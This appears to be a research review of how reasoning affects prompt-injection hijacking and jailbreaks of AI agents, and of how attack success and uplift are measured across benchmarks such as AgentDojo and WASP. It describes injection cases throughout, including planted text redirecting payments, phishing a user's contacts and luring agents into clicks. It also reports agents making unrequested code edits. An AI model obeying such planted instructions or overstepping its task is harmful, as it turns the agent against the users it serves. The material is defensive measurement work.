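# How reasoning models strengthen attacks on AI systems, and how that uplift is measured

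## Reasoning models, prompt injection and the meaning of uplift

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question or takes an action. These steps can run to thousands of words, and they help most with problems that need planning, such as mathematics, programming or multi-step computer tasks. Companies now connect reasoning models to email, web browsers and payment systems to act on a user's behalf, which makes the models worth attacking. An outsider who slips an instruction into something the model reads may be able to redirect it and use its planning ability for their own ends.

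Experiments are needed to determine whether reasoning helps the attacker on balance. Written reasoning steps can help a hijacked system carry out a complicated theft, but they can also help it detect that nobody with authority requested the theft. A reasoning model can also be the attacker, writing and revising messages to overcome another model's refusals.

### How an agent works

An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt. The model responds with either a final reply or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the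 whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, which may take hundreds of rounds. The growing prompt also includes the model's own reasoning, so the model reads what it wrote at earlier steps.

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the loop for web-browsing agents in notation. At step t, the agent has a history h_t = {x, o_1, a_1, …, o_t}, where x is the user's task, each o is an observation, such as a web page, and each a is an action the agent took. The next action, a_t = A(h_t), depends on the whole history. The user's words and a stranger's web page are therefore in the same sequence, and the model has no reliable way to treat the user's words as instructions and the web page only as information.

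Developers can label the text in a prompt. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role, ranked in priority from system to developer, user and assistant. The role indicates how much weight the model should give a passage, but does not stop it from acting on text that deserves none. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traced many attacks on language models to this lack of separation between data and instructions, and compared the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old trick in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

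In each round, a reasoning model adds a stage between receiving a tool's output and making the next tool call. It writes about what the user wanted, whether the new information fits, and which tool to call with what values. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, recorded this stage in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on simulated banking tasks. At the step where the agent first read a planted instruction, it wrote a median of 1,145 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) before it acted. In one run, its reasoning mistook the planted text for a note from the user and went back and forth between the user's task and the note. The agent ended up redirecting a scheduled payment to the attacker's account. Thinking can be switched off in Qwen3-8B, in which case the same model goes straight to the tool call without writing such a passage.

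### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker puts into the text an AI system reads to make the system do what the attacker wants. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person using the system. For example, a customer might tell a shoe shop's chatbot, which is set up to discuss only shoes, to forget that rule and write a poem about the sea. The injection has worked if the chatbot writes the poem.

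In an indirect injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file that an agent will read. For example, a recipe site might include a line asking any AI that reads the page to end its summary with the word "pineapple". If a user asks an agent to summarize the page and the summary ends with "pineapple", the agent has followed an instruction its user didn't give. The injected goal is what the planted text asks the agent to achieve. It is harmless in this example, but in a real attack it might be to make a payment or steal a file. The attacker only needs to be able to edit something the agent will read, and the victim is often the agent's user.

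A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to provide help its safety training should make it refuse. As a harmless example, suppose developers train a test model never to reveal the ending of a certain novel. A user asks it to write a scene in which two librarians discuss the last chapter, and the model reveals the ending.

The boundaries between these terms are disputed. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct injections as "direct prompting attacks". Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post about a NIST report of the same name, called it a misclassification to treat jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. How each attack succeeds is what matters for measuring the effect of reasoning. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces an answer, whereas an injection against an agent usually succeeds only when the agent acts, often over several steps.

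### Where reasoning can change the outcome

Reasoning can help a hijacked agent carry out those several steps for its attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes injected goals that include sending an innocuous email to a stranger and sending a personalised phishing message to everyone the user is meeting that day. An attacker can state either goal in one sentence. For the phishing goal, the agent has to consult a calendar, collect names and addresses and write every message, but the injected sentence need not explain how. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Plainly worded injections succeeded against the model Qwen-Flash in 66% of banking cases with thinking on, compared with 33% with thinking off. The increase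 suggests that reasoning improved the execution of injected goals more than it improved their detection, although a success rate alone cannot separate the two.

Reasoning can also help create the attack. In the automated testing that NIST describes, an attacker model writes a jailbreak, a target model responds, and a judge decides whether the response is harmful. The attacker model then refines its attempt, with no person involved. An attacker model that reasons better might work out why the target refused and plan several turns ahead. Researchers have begun to let reasoning models conduct entire jailbreak conversations.

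A target model can also use its reasoning to defend itself, by comparing what it has just read with what the user asked for. An agent asked to summarise a recipe has no reason to move money, and a few sentences of reasoning may be enough to establish that. But the same reasoning might instead plan how to carry out the injected instruction, so it can either hinder or help a hijacking. Which effect is stronger differs between models. Jia and colleagues found that thinking lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B and raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

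### AgentDojo

Those three models were all tested on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test bed used in much of the research on hijacked agents. It has four simulated settings, or suites, each with its own data, tools, user tasks and injected goals. In the banking suite, for instance, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the injected goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker. The planted text is somewhere the agent has to look to do the user's task. Pairing every user task with every injected goal in the same suite gives 629 cases.

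| Suite | What the agent handles | User tasks | Injected goals | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Messages, web pages, files | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, car hire | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Payments and statements | 16 | 9 | 144 |

Ordinary program code determines each outcome by inspecting the simulated accounts after the run, for example to see whether money moved or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. Separate checks test whether the agent completed the user's task, with and without an attack present. This is useful because an attack can succeed while the agent also completes the task, so a user who checks only the task will see nothing wrong. Wang and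 colleagues call this outcome "stealthy parasitism".

AgentDojo comes with a handful of ready-made attacks, and a low success rate for them is weak evidence that an agent is safe. These attacks are static, meaning they were written in advance for agents in general. An adaptive attack changes in response to what a particular target does. When CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest ready-made attack succeeded in 11% of Workspace cases. Human testers then developed new attacks against that model on some of the tasks, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had held back.

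### Attack success rate

All these percentages are attack success rates (ASRs), the share of attacks that meet a study's criterion for success. The criterion matters a great deal, because an agent can start to follow the injected goal (an intermediate success) without completing it (an end-to-end success). One AgentDojo goal in the travel suite has two parts, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing out the user's personal information. GPT-4o, the model that Debenedetti and colleagues studied most closely, often did one but never both. Such failures to complete an injected goal also help explain why stronger models were easier to hijack in 2024.

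Jia and colleagues scored the same set of banking episodes both ways, using Qwen3-8B with thinking off. The attack success rate (ASR) was 48% when they counted any harmful action that included the attacker's details, such as a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. It was 34% under AgentDojo's own check, which requires the whole goal to be met. Better reasoning could raise the lower figure without changing the higher one.

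The number of attempts matters as much. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on another try. ASR at k attempts is the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

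For p = 2%, this gives 2% at one attempt, about 26% at 15 and about 87% at 100. The increase comes from repeated attempts, with no improvement in the attack itself.

The formula applies to a single case with a constant p, and it is misleading when p is the average across a whole benchmark. CAISI repeated attacks with five injected goals 25 times each, and the average ASR rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the ASR would have reached nearly 100%. Cases differ in difficulty, so the same average can produce different results over repeated attempts. If a hundred cases each have a 2% chance of success per attempt, a hundred attempts at each will break about 87 of them. If ten cases have a 20% chance and the other ninety have none, the average for a single attempt is still 2%, but repeated attempts can't break more than ten. The ASR at k attempts therefore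 has to be measured by running k attempts on each case.

Repeated attempts can also be mistaken for a better attack method. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the output more random, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier evaluation, with a different judge, had reported 31% for a single try, and less than 60% for most of the purpose-built jailbreaks it tested on that model. Some of the requests were barely harmful; one asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

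### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the change in attack success when reasoning or capability is added and everything else stays fixed. If 20% of hijacking attempts succeed with thinking off and 30% succeed with thinking on, the uplift is 10 percentage points. If only 12% succeed with thinking on, the uplift is minus 8 points, and the reasoning has protected the agent.

"Everything else" means at least the attack, the task, the tools, the number of attempts and the criterion for success. Chouldechova and colleagues compare a mismatch to a flawed medical trial that sets two-year survival on one treatment against three-year survival on another. They found the same flaw in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. The method that scored 89% was allowed up to 392 responses per request, while the one that scored 31% was allowed only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt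 has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

Holding the tools fixed also means keeping their descriptions in the same place in the prompt. When Jia and colleagues moved the descriptions from their usual place to a position after the newest content, the ASR on the banking tasks fell from 48% to 29%, with the same model and tasks. To compare thinking on and off, they therefore replayed each episode up to the moment the agent first read the injection, checked that the prompt was byte-for-byte identical, and ran the agent onward from there several times in each mode. Qwen's recommended settings for randomness differ between the modes, so they also ran the non-thinking agent with the thinking agent's settings, which changed the ASR by one point. A limitation of this method is that the replayed histories came from Qwen3-8B with thinking off, so every other agent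 had to continue from a transcript it might not have produced itself.

Comparing an older model without reasoning to a newer one with it is a much looser test of what reasoning adds, because the newer model will usually differ in size, training data and safety training too. The result measures the combined effect of all these differences.

Another difficulty is that jailbreak studies often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The judge tends to count failed attacks as successes on one system and to miss successful attacks on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. If switching reasoning on changes the length or style of a model's answers, the judge's errors may also change and produce an uplift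 that does not exist.

Even a well-matched comparison needs repeated runs, and comparisons of thinking agents need more of them. For the Qwen3 and Llama-based models in the experiments by Jia and colleagues, two runs of the same case gave the same result 90 to 99% of the time with thinking off, but only 65 to 94% of the time with thinking on. In the travel suite, thinking lowered the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B by 4.6 points over repeated runs, but a study that ran each case once would have found an increase 14% of the time.

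## Theory: how a short planted instruction can become a complete attack

A planted instruction is often a single sentence, while the attack it asks for can take dozens of actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the notes in a shared folder, and an outsider has added a line asking for the final budget to go to the new auditor. The line names no file, address or tool, so the agent has to work these out for the attack to succeed, and keep going if the first try fails. Three abilities could let it do this: keeping to a goal (goal maintenance), supplying missing details (gap filling) and working out what a text is asking for (inference of implicit intent). Users want all three in ordinary work, and each can also help an agent resist such attacks.

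### Three abilities that can serve either side

Goal maintenance keeps an agent working toward an objective through many steps and obstacles, which helps the attacker once the agent has adopted the attacker's goal. If the email system rejects the budget because the file is too large, an agent that loses track easily may go back to the notes, ending the attack. A more persistent agent might compress the file or send a link instead, much as some agents have worked around restrictions with no attacker present. Goal maintenance can also protect the user, because an agent that holds to the user's original goal is harder to divert and may return to that goal after straying.

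Some attacks try to shift an agent away from the user's goal gradually. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many turns, includes one called objective drifting. For example, a user tells a shopping agent to look for low prices, but the product descriptions it reads, each of which looks harmless by itself, keep promoting other priorities, such as a brand.

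In gap filling, the agent works out the files, tools and order of steps that an instruction leaves out. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know how the victim's files are organised, and can use the same sentence against many victims. In the budget example, the agent would search for the latest version, look up the auditor and choose how to send the file. The search can also expose the attack, for instance if the agent finds that the "auditor" has an outside address and no history with the company. The agent may also decide that too much is missing and ask the user.

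An agent that infers implicit intent can act on a request that a text only implies, much as people usually take "the printer is out of paper" as a request to refill it. An attacker could therefore remark that the auditor is still waiting for the budget instead of giving a command, and a filter that looks for commands might miss it. The defence relies on the same kind of inference, because an agent can consider why somebody would put a request for the budget in a folder of notes.

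### Diversion and completion

An injection succeeds end to end only if it diverts the agent and the agent then completes the injected goal, so

P(end-to-end success) = P(diverted) × P(completed, given diverted).

A more capable agent can be either safer or more dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose injections divert a weak agent 60% of the time, and it then completes the attacker's goal 10% of the time. The attack success rate is 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. A stronger agent is diverted only 20% of the time but then completes the goal 80% of the time, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Attacks on the stronger agent succeed more than twice as often, even though it is diverted a third as often. It would be safer than the weak agent only if its diversion rate fell below 7.5%.

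Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability, so a small improvement at each step can raise completion from 10% to 80%. If a goal takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right with probability s, independently of the others, it completes the goal with probability s^10. That is about 11% for s = 0.8 and 82% for s = 0.98. This is only a rough model, because real agents can notice and correct their mistakes.

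However, completion can't rise above 100%, so an agent that already completes 80% of the goals it adopts can become at most 1.25 times as dangerous through better execution. Planted instructions could still divert it much less often. Reasoning might therefore raise attack success in agents that often fail at what they attempt, but lower it in agents that seldom fail.

The two factors are also not independent. Researchers can measure completion only in cases where diversion happened, so a change that prevents some diversions also changes which cases they measure completion in.

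### WASP: measuring the two stages separately

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured both stages for agents that use websites. They ran working copies of GitLab, a site for managing code, and of a forum modelled on Reddit. The attacker could do only what any user can, such as open an issue or write a post. The attacker had 21 possible goals, including deleting the user's project, taking ownership of it and changing the email address on the user's account. They tested each goal with two easy user tasks, such as upvoting a post, and two forms of injection, for a total of 84 attacks per agent.

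An attack counted as an end-to-end success if program code found that the attacker's intended outcome had occurred on the site. It counted as an intermediate success if GPT-4o, after reading the agent's reasoning and actions, judged that the injection had diverted the agent. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that every end-to-end success was also an intermediate success.

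| Agent | Diverted | Completed the goal | Completed, once diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, page as text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, page as text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool-calling loop | 53.6% | 0% | 0% |
| o1, tool-calling loop | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |

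o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was both the easiest to divert and the most likely to finish. GPT-4o-mini ran in the same kind of loop and completed none of the 45 goals it started on, compared with 14 of 72 for o1. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also had thinking on, did no better than the non-reasoning models. Its software was clumsier, though: it had to move a mouse around a simulated desktop and log in to the sites by itself.

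A second run of o1 shows how the stages can depend on each other. When Evtimov and colleagues moved the description of the agent's capabilities from the system role to the developer role, diversions fell from 72 to 49, but completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13. In net terms, nearly all the diversions this change prevented would not have led to completed attacks.

The results also show how much goal maintenance depends on the software around the model. In the set-up used for GPT-4o, the agent saw the current page, its web address and the user's original task at each step, but nothing from earlier pages. One form of injection stated the attacker's goal in ordinary text on the first page, so the agent could no longer see it after moving on. When GPT-4o received text and screenshots, these injections diverted it in 10 of 42 cases, and it completed none of the attacker's goals. The other form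 put the goal in the web address of the next page, where the agent could still see it. These injections diverted GPT-4o in 26 cases, and it completed three of the goals. o1, whose software kept a few earlier pages in view, completed more of the plain-text goals, with ten compared with four of the others.

In one recorded run, the user asked GPT-4o to comment on a GitLab issue. The injection sent it to the account settings to make the user's profile public. Once there, it went back to looking for an issue to comment on, but it had lost the address of the right one, and it failed at both tasks.

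### Why incompetence protected agents, and why that is ending

Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle for the attacker was the agent's limited ability to complete the attack. They labelled 21 of GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that its first action served the attacker in nearly half. After that, it sometimes returned to the user's task, and often got confused and clicked on irrelevant things. The published version of the paper calls this "security by incompetence". The agents also did poorly on ordinary tasks from the same two sites with no injections, where o1 succeeded 21% of the time and GPT-4o at most 19%.

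This protection fades as developers make agents more capable, because an agent that gets better at finding the right button or recovering from an error for its user can also do so for an attacker. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, later ran WASP on other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash started on 44.1% of the attacker's goals and completed 14.3%. It therefore completed about one in three of the goals it started, a higher share than any agent in the original study.

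On simulated tools, newer models complete injected attacks almost as often as they attempt them. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models with seven fixed injection templates on 130 AgentDojo cases. Their strict score required the exact outcome the attacker wanted, while their loose score counted any attempt at the harmful action. The two rates differed by at most 5.4 percentage points, the gap for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (90.0% and 95.4%). This somewhat overstates completion, because a case counted as a success if any of the seven templates worked. AgentDojo goals also tend to need fewer steps than WASP's.

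Resistance to diversion protects the best recent models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, WASP diverted GPT-5 in none of the 84 cases and Gemini 3 Pro in one, though Gemini 3 Pro did complete the attacker's goal in that case. However, WASP may be too easy a test for such models. Its attacks are static, and *ceLLMate* (2025) criticised it for no longer challenging defences. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) also points out that an agent can post the comment one WASP task asks for without reading the text that holds the injection, so it can avoid diversion without having resisted the injection.

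A model's resistance to injected instructions is also a less stable protection than an inability to carry out the attack, because a better-written injection can overcome resistance. Fixed templates succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 0.8% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. On banking tasks, a pool of attacks from human testers and automated searches succeeded in 19.0% of cases.

### Reasoning that justifies a planted request

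Recorded reasoning shows how a model can come to treat a planted request as part of its job. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted persuasive text with a button or link in copies of six popular websites. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked. GPT-5 clicked in 13% of 630 trials, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, clicked in 43%. A click is closer to an intermediate success than to an end-to-end one, because they did not test what an agent would do on the attacker's page.

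In one trial, the user wanted to know the new deadline given in an email. The email contained a planted button, with text saying that a click was necessary and that other people had used the button. DeepSeek-R1 connected this text to the missing deadline, reasoned that it needed to click the button to reveal the rest of the message, and clicked. The model had inferred an implicit intent, which helped the attacker by making the click seem part of the user's task. Goal maintenance also helped the attacker, because the model kept pursuing the deadline and so tried to get past what seemed to be an obstacle.

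Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much the same when a fake policy notice replaced restaurant reviews that the user wanted to read. It reasoned that it had to accept the terms to see the reviews. On a related task, where the message was friendlier and offered a shortcut, it noticed that several "reviews" were identical and seemed designed to send it to another site, so it told the user and did not click. The model's ability to work out what a text was for led it to follow the attack in the first task and to warn the user in the second.

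These traces don't prove that the written reasoning caused the clicks. GPT-5 clicked one planted button with no visible reasoning, although the planted text included a request for brevity and the model may have reasoned out of view. Gemini 2.5 Flash decided to follow an injection in one run and to ignore it as a distraction in another with the same set-up.

Stronger evidence that apparent relevance matters comes from experiments that varied it. Korgul and colleagues reworded injections for two user tasks to mention what the user was doing, for example by offering access to "the event details" instead of "the content". They changed no more than a fifth of the text, but the attacks' average success rate across six models rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the food-delivery task. The samples were small, with 35 injections per model for each task, and success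 against DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly on food delivery. WASP also found that an injection diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet less often when it did not mention the user's task (32% of the time instead of 50%).

A planted request may not need to be persuasive if it looks like more of the work the user asked for. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained text that software could extract but a reader could not see, including a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Both assistants noticed that this problem was not on the printed page but still solved it correctly.

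They did not follow the other hidden requests, which asked them to identify themselves, to deal with a cryptographic signature and to repeat a phrase from *The Shining*. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions. They probably included the extra problem because, unlike a signature, it fit the request for a complete answer sheet. It is debatable whether including it was a failure. Claude told the user where the problem came from and said it had included it for completeness, which a teacher might appreciate. But an outsider had still added to the agent's work, even though the agent noticed the addition. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

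### When agents hold back

An agent that could fill in missing details does not always do so. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, under its default prompt, never completed an injected goal in their AgentDojo trials. In recorded runs, it often put off financial actions that lacked details. To reduce this, they added a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. With this prompt, fixed templates succeeded in 1.5% of cases, so caution about missing details was not the model's only protection. But the pool of stronger attacks on banking tasks then succeeded in 97.6% of cases. A sentence or two in the prompt can evidently stop an agent from asking before it pays, and developers have a commercial reason to add such a prompt, since users do not want an assistant that constantly interrupts them.

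More reasoning does not necessarily make an agent more careful about whether to act. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents should have left the programs alone, but they made needless edits in 35 to 65% of cases. Sometimes, as in Howard's quiz, they recognised the situation and carried on anyway, making edits after they had established that the bug was gone.

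Gloaguen and colleagues then varied how much GPT-5.4 mini reasoned. From the lowest of four effort settings to the highest, the share of cases in which it correctly left the code alone rose only from 61.5% to 65.8%, well within the margin of error. The wording of the request mattered much more:

| Instruction to GPT-5.4 mini | Correctly left the code alone |
|---|---|
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 36.5% |
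| Reproduce the bug first, then address it | 47.5% |
| Bug report only | 60.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change | 88.5% |

This experiment had no attacker, so it bears on hijacking only indirectly. It counts against the idea that longer reasoning will lead an agent to check whether an action is still wanted. It also provides no evidence that longer reasoning makes an agent more inclined to act, which the hijacking results might suggest. Permission to do nothing also made the model skip needed work more often. When the bug was only partly fixed, GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone 93.6% of the time with the last instruction in the table, up from 77.3% with the bug report only.

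### Testing gap filling on its own

If short injections are dangerous because the target model fills in the gaps, reasoning should help the attacker most when the injection leaves the most out. Few experiments vary how much detail an injection supplies. In WASP, the injection tells the agent which page to visit, so the attacker has already filled part of the gap. In AgentLAB's task-injection attack, the attacker's own planning model works out the sequence of tool calls and invents plausible steps to link them to the user's task. The success of such an attack therefore gives little evidence of what the target could have worked out alone.

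*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tests attacks by a seller who controls only the text attached to its own product and knows nothing about the user. The agent, running on GPT-5, can read the user's notes. One version of the injection tells the agent to keep the product at the centre of its advice. Another also tells it, in general terms, to connect the product to the user's circumstances, which the agent has to find out for itself.

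In one of three test environments, the simulated user chose the product 11.8% of the time with neutral text, 43.8% with the first injection and 79.9% with the second. The agent never used the user's private notes to support the product with the first injection, but did so in 93.1% of cases with the second. Adding one generic direction, the same for every user, was therefore enough to produce a personal sales pitch. The added direction had a smaller effect in the other two environments, where it raised the rate by 16.7 and 4.9 percentage points. The increase was smallest where the software already gave the agent relevant facts about the user, so the direction had less to add.

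The finished pitch worked because it fitted the user's needs, while length alone had little effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues replayed 43 of the agent's proposals to simulated users. Lengthening the proposals from the first injection raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%. Users accepted 90.7% of proposals that were correctly matched to their needs, even though these were shorter than the originals.

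There was also some evidence of goal maintenance in 25 longer conversations. When the simulated user resisted, 31.3% of the agent's next replies still supported the seller's goal, compared with 20.8% without an injection. The difference is small and comes from only a few tasks.

This study does not isolate gap filling, because the second injection called for an extra kind of reasoning and the reasoning model stayed the same throughout. A cleaner test would use versions of each injected goal at several levels of detail. The least detailed version would state only the goal, the next would name the files and recipients, and the most detailed would list every step in order. Harmless padding could make the versions equally long, so that length alone would not make one look more suspicious. Each version would run with thinking on and off, from identical histories, with diversion and completion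 scored separately.

Suppose that thinking raised completion from 20% to 60% when the injection stated only the goal, and from 70% to 75% when it listed every step. The 35-point difference between the two gains, 40 points and 5 points, would be the contribution of gap filling. If thinking helped just as much with every step listed, the benefit would have to come from elsewhere, such as making fewer errors or staying on the goal for longer. Making a tool fail partway through some runs would help to show whether staying on the goal contributes.

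The test would also need a control for diversion. Thinking might cause an agent to reject difficult or suspicious injections and follow only the easy ones, which would raise its completion rate without improving its ability. The experimenters could check for this by giving the agent the same goals, at the same levels of detail, as direct requests from its user. The agent would then have no reason to resist a harmless version of the goal, so any remaining effect of thinking would come from its ability to carry out the goal.

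## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same agent

Attacking the same model with thinking on and off comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, but the results have been inconsistent. Thinking cut the success rate of planted instructions by more than a third in some tests and doubled it in others.

### Early evidence that longer reasoning protects models

In early 2025, the evidence suggested that models became harder to attack as they reasoned for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much computation the models spent on an answer, known as inference-time compute, by letting them reason for less or more time. In one test, a model had to answer a factual question from a web page that contained both the answer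 and planted instructions to output a particular word instead. With more reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings, although the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much the model was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five compute levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed.

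Reasoning did not help against every attack. When another model rewrote harmful requests to get them past o1's refusals, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. It usually removed the obvious bad intent, which left a request that the rules did not clearly forbid. Longer reasoning can't resolve that ambiguity, though it may help a model apply a rule.

In another test, longer reasoning helped the attacker up to a point. The models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with examples of wrong answers. In one version, the attacker wanted the models to output the correct answer multiplied by seven. This attack failed at the lowest levels of compute, became more successful as compute increased, and then stopped working as compute increased further. Zaremba and colleagues believe the models at the lowest levels lacked the compute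 to work out what the attacker wanted. The web-page test could not have shown much of this effect, because outputting one word takes no planning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the idea on 12 open-weight models. They set a budget of between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens, cutting off models that reached it and prompting those that stopped early to continue. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. The prompts told the models not to follow instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues think the extra reasoning helped the models recognise and obey this rule. Larger budgets barely changed how often the models refused harmful requests.

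Checking the reasoning instead of the final answer reversed the results. For the 14-billion-parameter model R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases where the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to under 20% as the reasoning budget grew. Longer reasoning gives the planted instruction more chances to appear, much as repeated attempts give an attack more chances to succeed.

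Wu and colleagues point out that this matters little when the attacker needs to change the final answer. A model could answer a planted question in its reasoning and fail the check there, even if it left the answer out of its reply. The danger is greater if a model can call tools while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write pretend tool calls in their reasoning. A Phi-4 reasoning model avoided unsafe calls in every case with a limit of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% of cases with a limit of 8,000. This is weak evidence about real agents, since the models had no working tools and 100 tokens leave little room for any call.

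### Replaying agents from the moment they read an injection

Jia and colleagues tested agents that had to use tools to carry out the attacker's goal. They replayed 521 recorded AgentDojo episodes up to the injection. For the Qwen3 models, they then continued each one eight times with thinking off and four times with thinking on. The rates below use the looser of their two criteria, which counts partly completed goals.

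| Agent | AgentDojo suite | ASR, thinking off | ASR, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Banking | 60% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Slack | 78% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | Workspace | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Travel | 49% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | All four | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 62% | 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |

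With thinking on, both Qwen3 models were harder to hijack, Nemotron and Gemini were easier to hijack, and SmolLM3 was about the same. Gemini's hijack rate rose in both suites, from 44% to 66% in banking and from 83% to 98% in Slack. DeepSeek-v4-flash followed the injection in none of 60 continuations with thinking off and one of 60 with thinking on, so it was too resistant to show an effect.

The increase for Nemotron is hard to interpret because so few attacks succeeded with thinking off. The model may have resisted the injections, or it may have been poor at using tools without reasoning first. The second explanation is realistic, since Jia and colleagues dropped another model, Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct, because it hardly ever called a tool in a pilot. With thinking off, Granite answered the user or asked questions instead. Comparing how often Nemotron completed ordinary user tasks in each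 mode would help separate the two explanations. The increase is probably not an artefact of scoring, since runs in which the reasoning hit the token limit counted as failed attacks.

### The read-time share

Jia and colleagues also asked whether reading an injection already determines if an agent will follow it, or if that depends on what the agent writes next. They measured this with what they call the read-time share.

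Let s be the state of an episode when the agent has just read the injection, and let p(s) be the probability that the agent will follow the injection from there. Let ȳ be the average of p(s) over all states, which is the overall attack success rate. Each continuation scores 1 if the agent follows the injection and 0 if it does not, so the variance of the scores is ȳ(1 − ȳ). This variance has two parts:

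ȳ(1 − ȳ) = Var[p(s)] + E[p(s)(1 − p(s))].

The first part comes from differences between states, which already exist when the agent reads the injection. The second comes from differences between continuations of the same state, which arise afterwards. The read-time share is the first part divided by the total:

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ)).

Suppose there are four states. With thinking off, the agent always follows the injection in two of them and never does in the other two. The average ȳ is 0.5, and both the variance of p(s) and the total variance are 0.25, so V = 1. With thinking on, the agent follows the injection 90% of the time in the first two states and 10% of the time in the others. The average is still 0.5, but each p(s) is now 0.4 away from it, so the variance of p(s) is 0.4² = 0.16 and V = 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. The attack success rate has not changed, but the outcome is no longer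 certain when the agent reads the injection.

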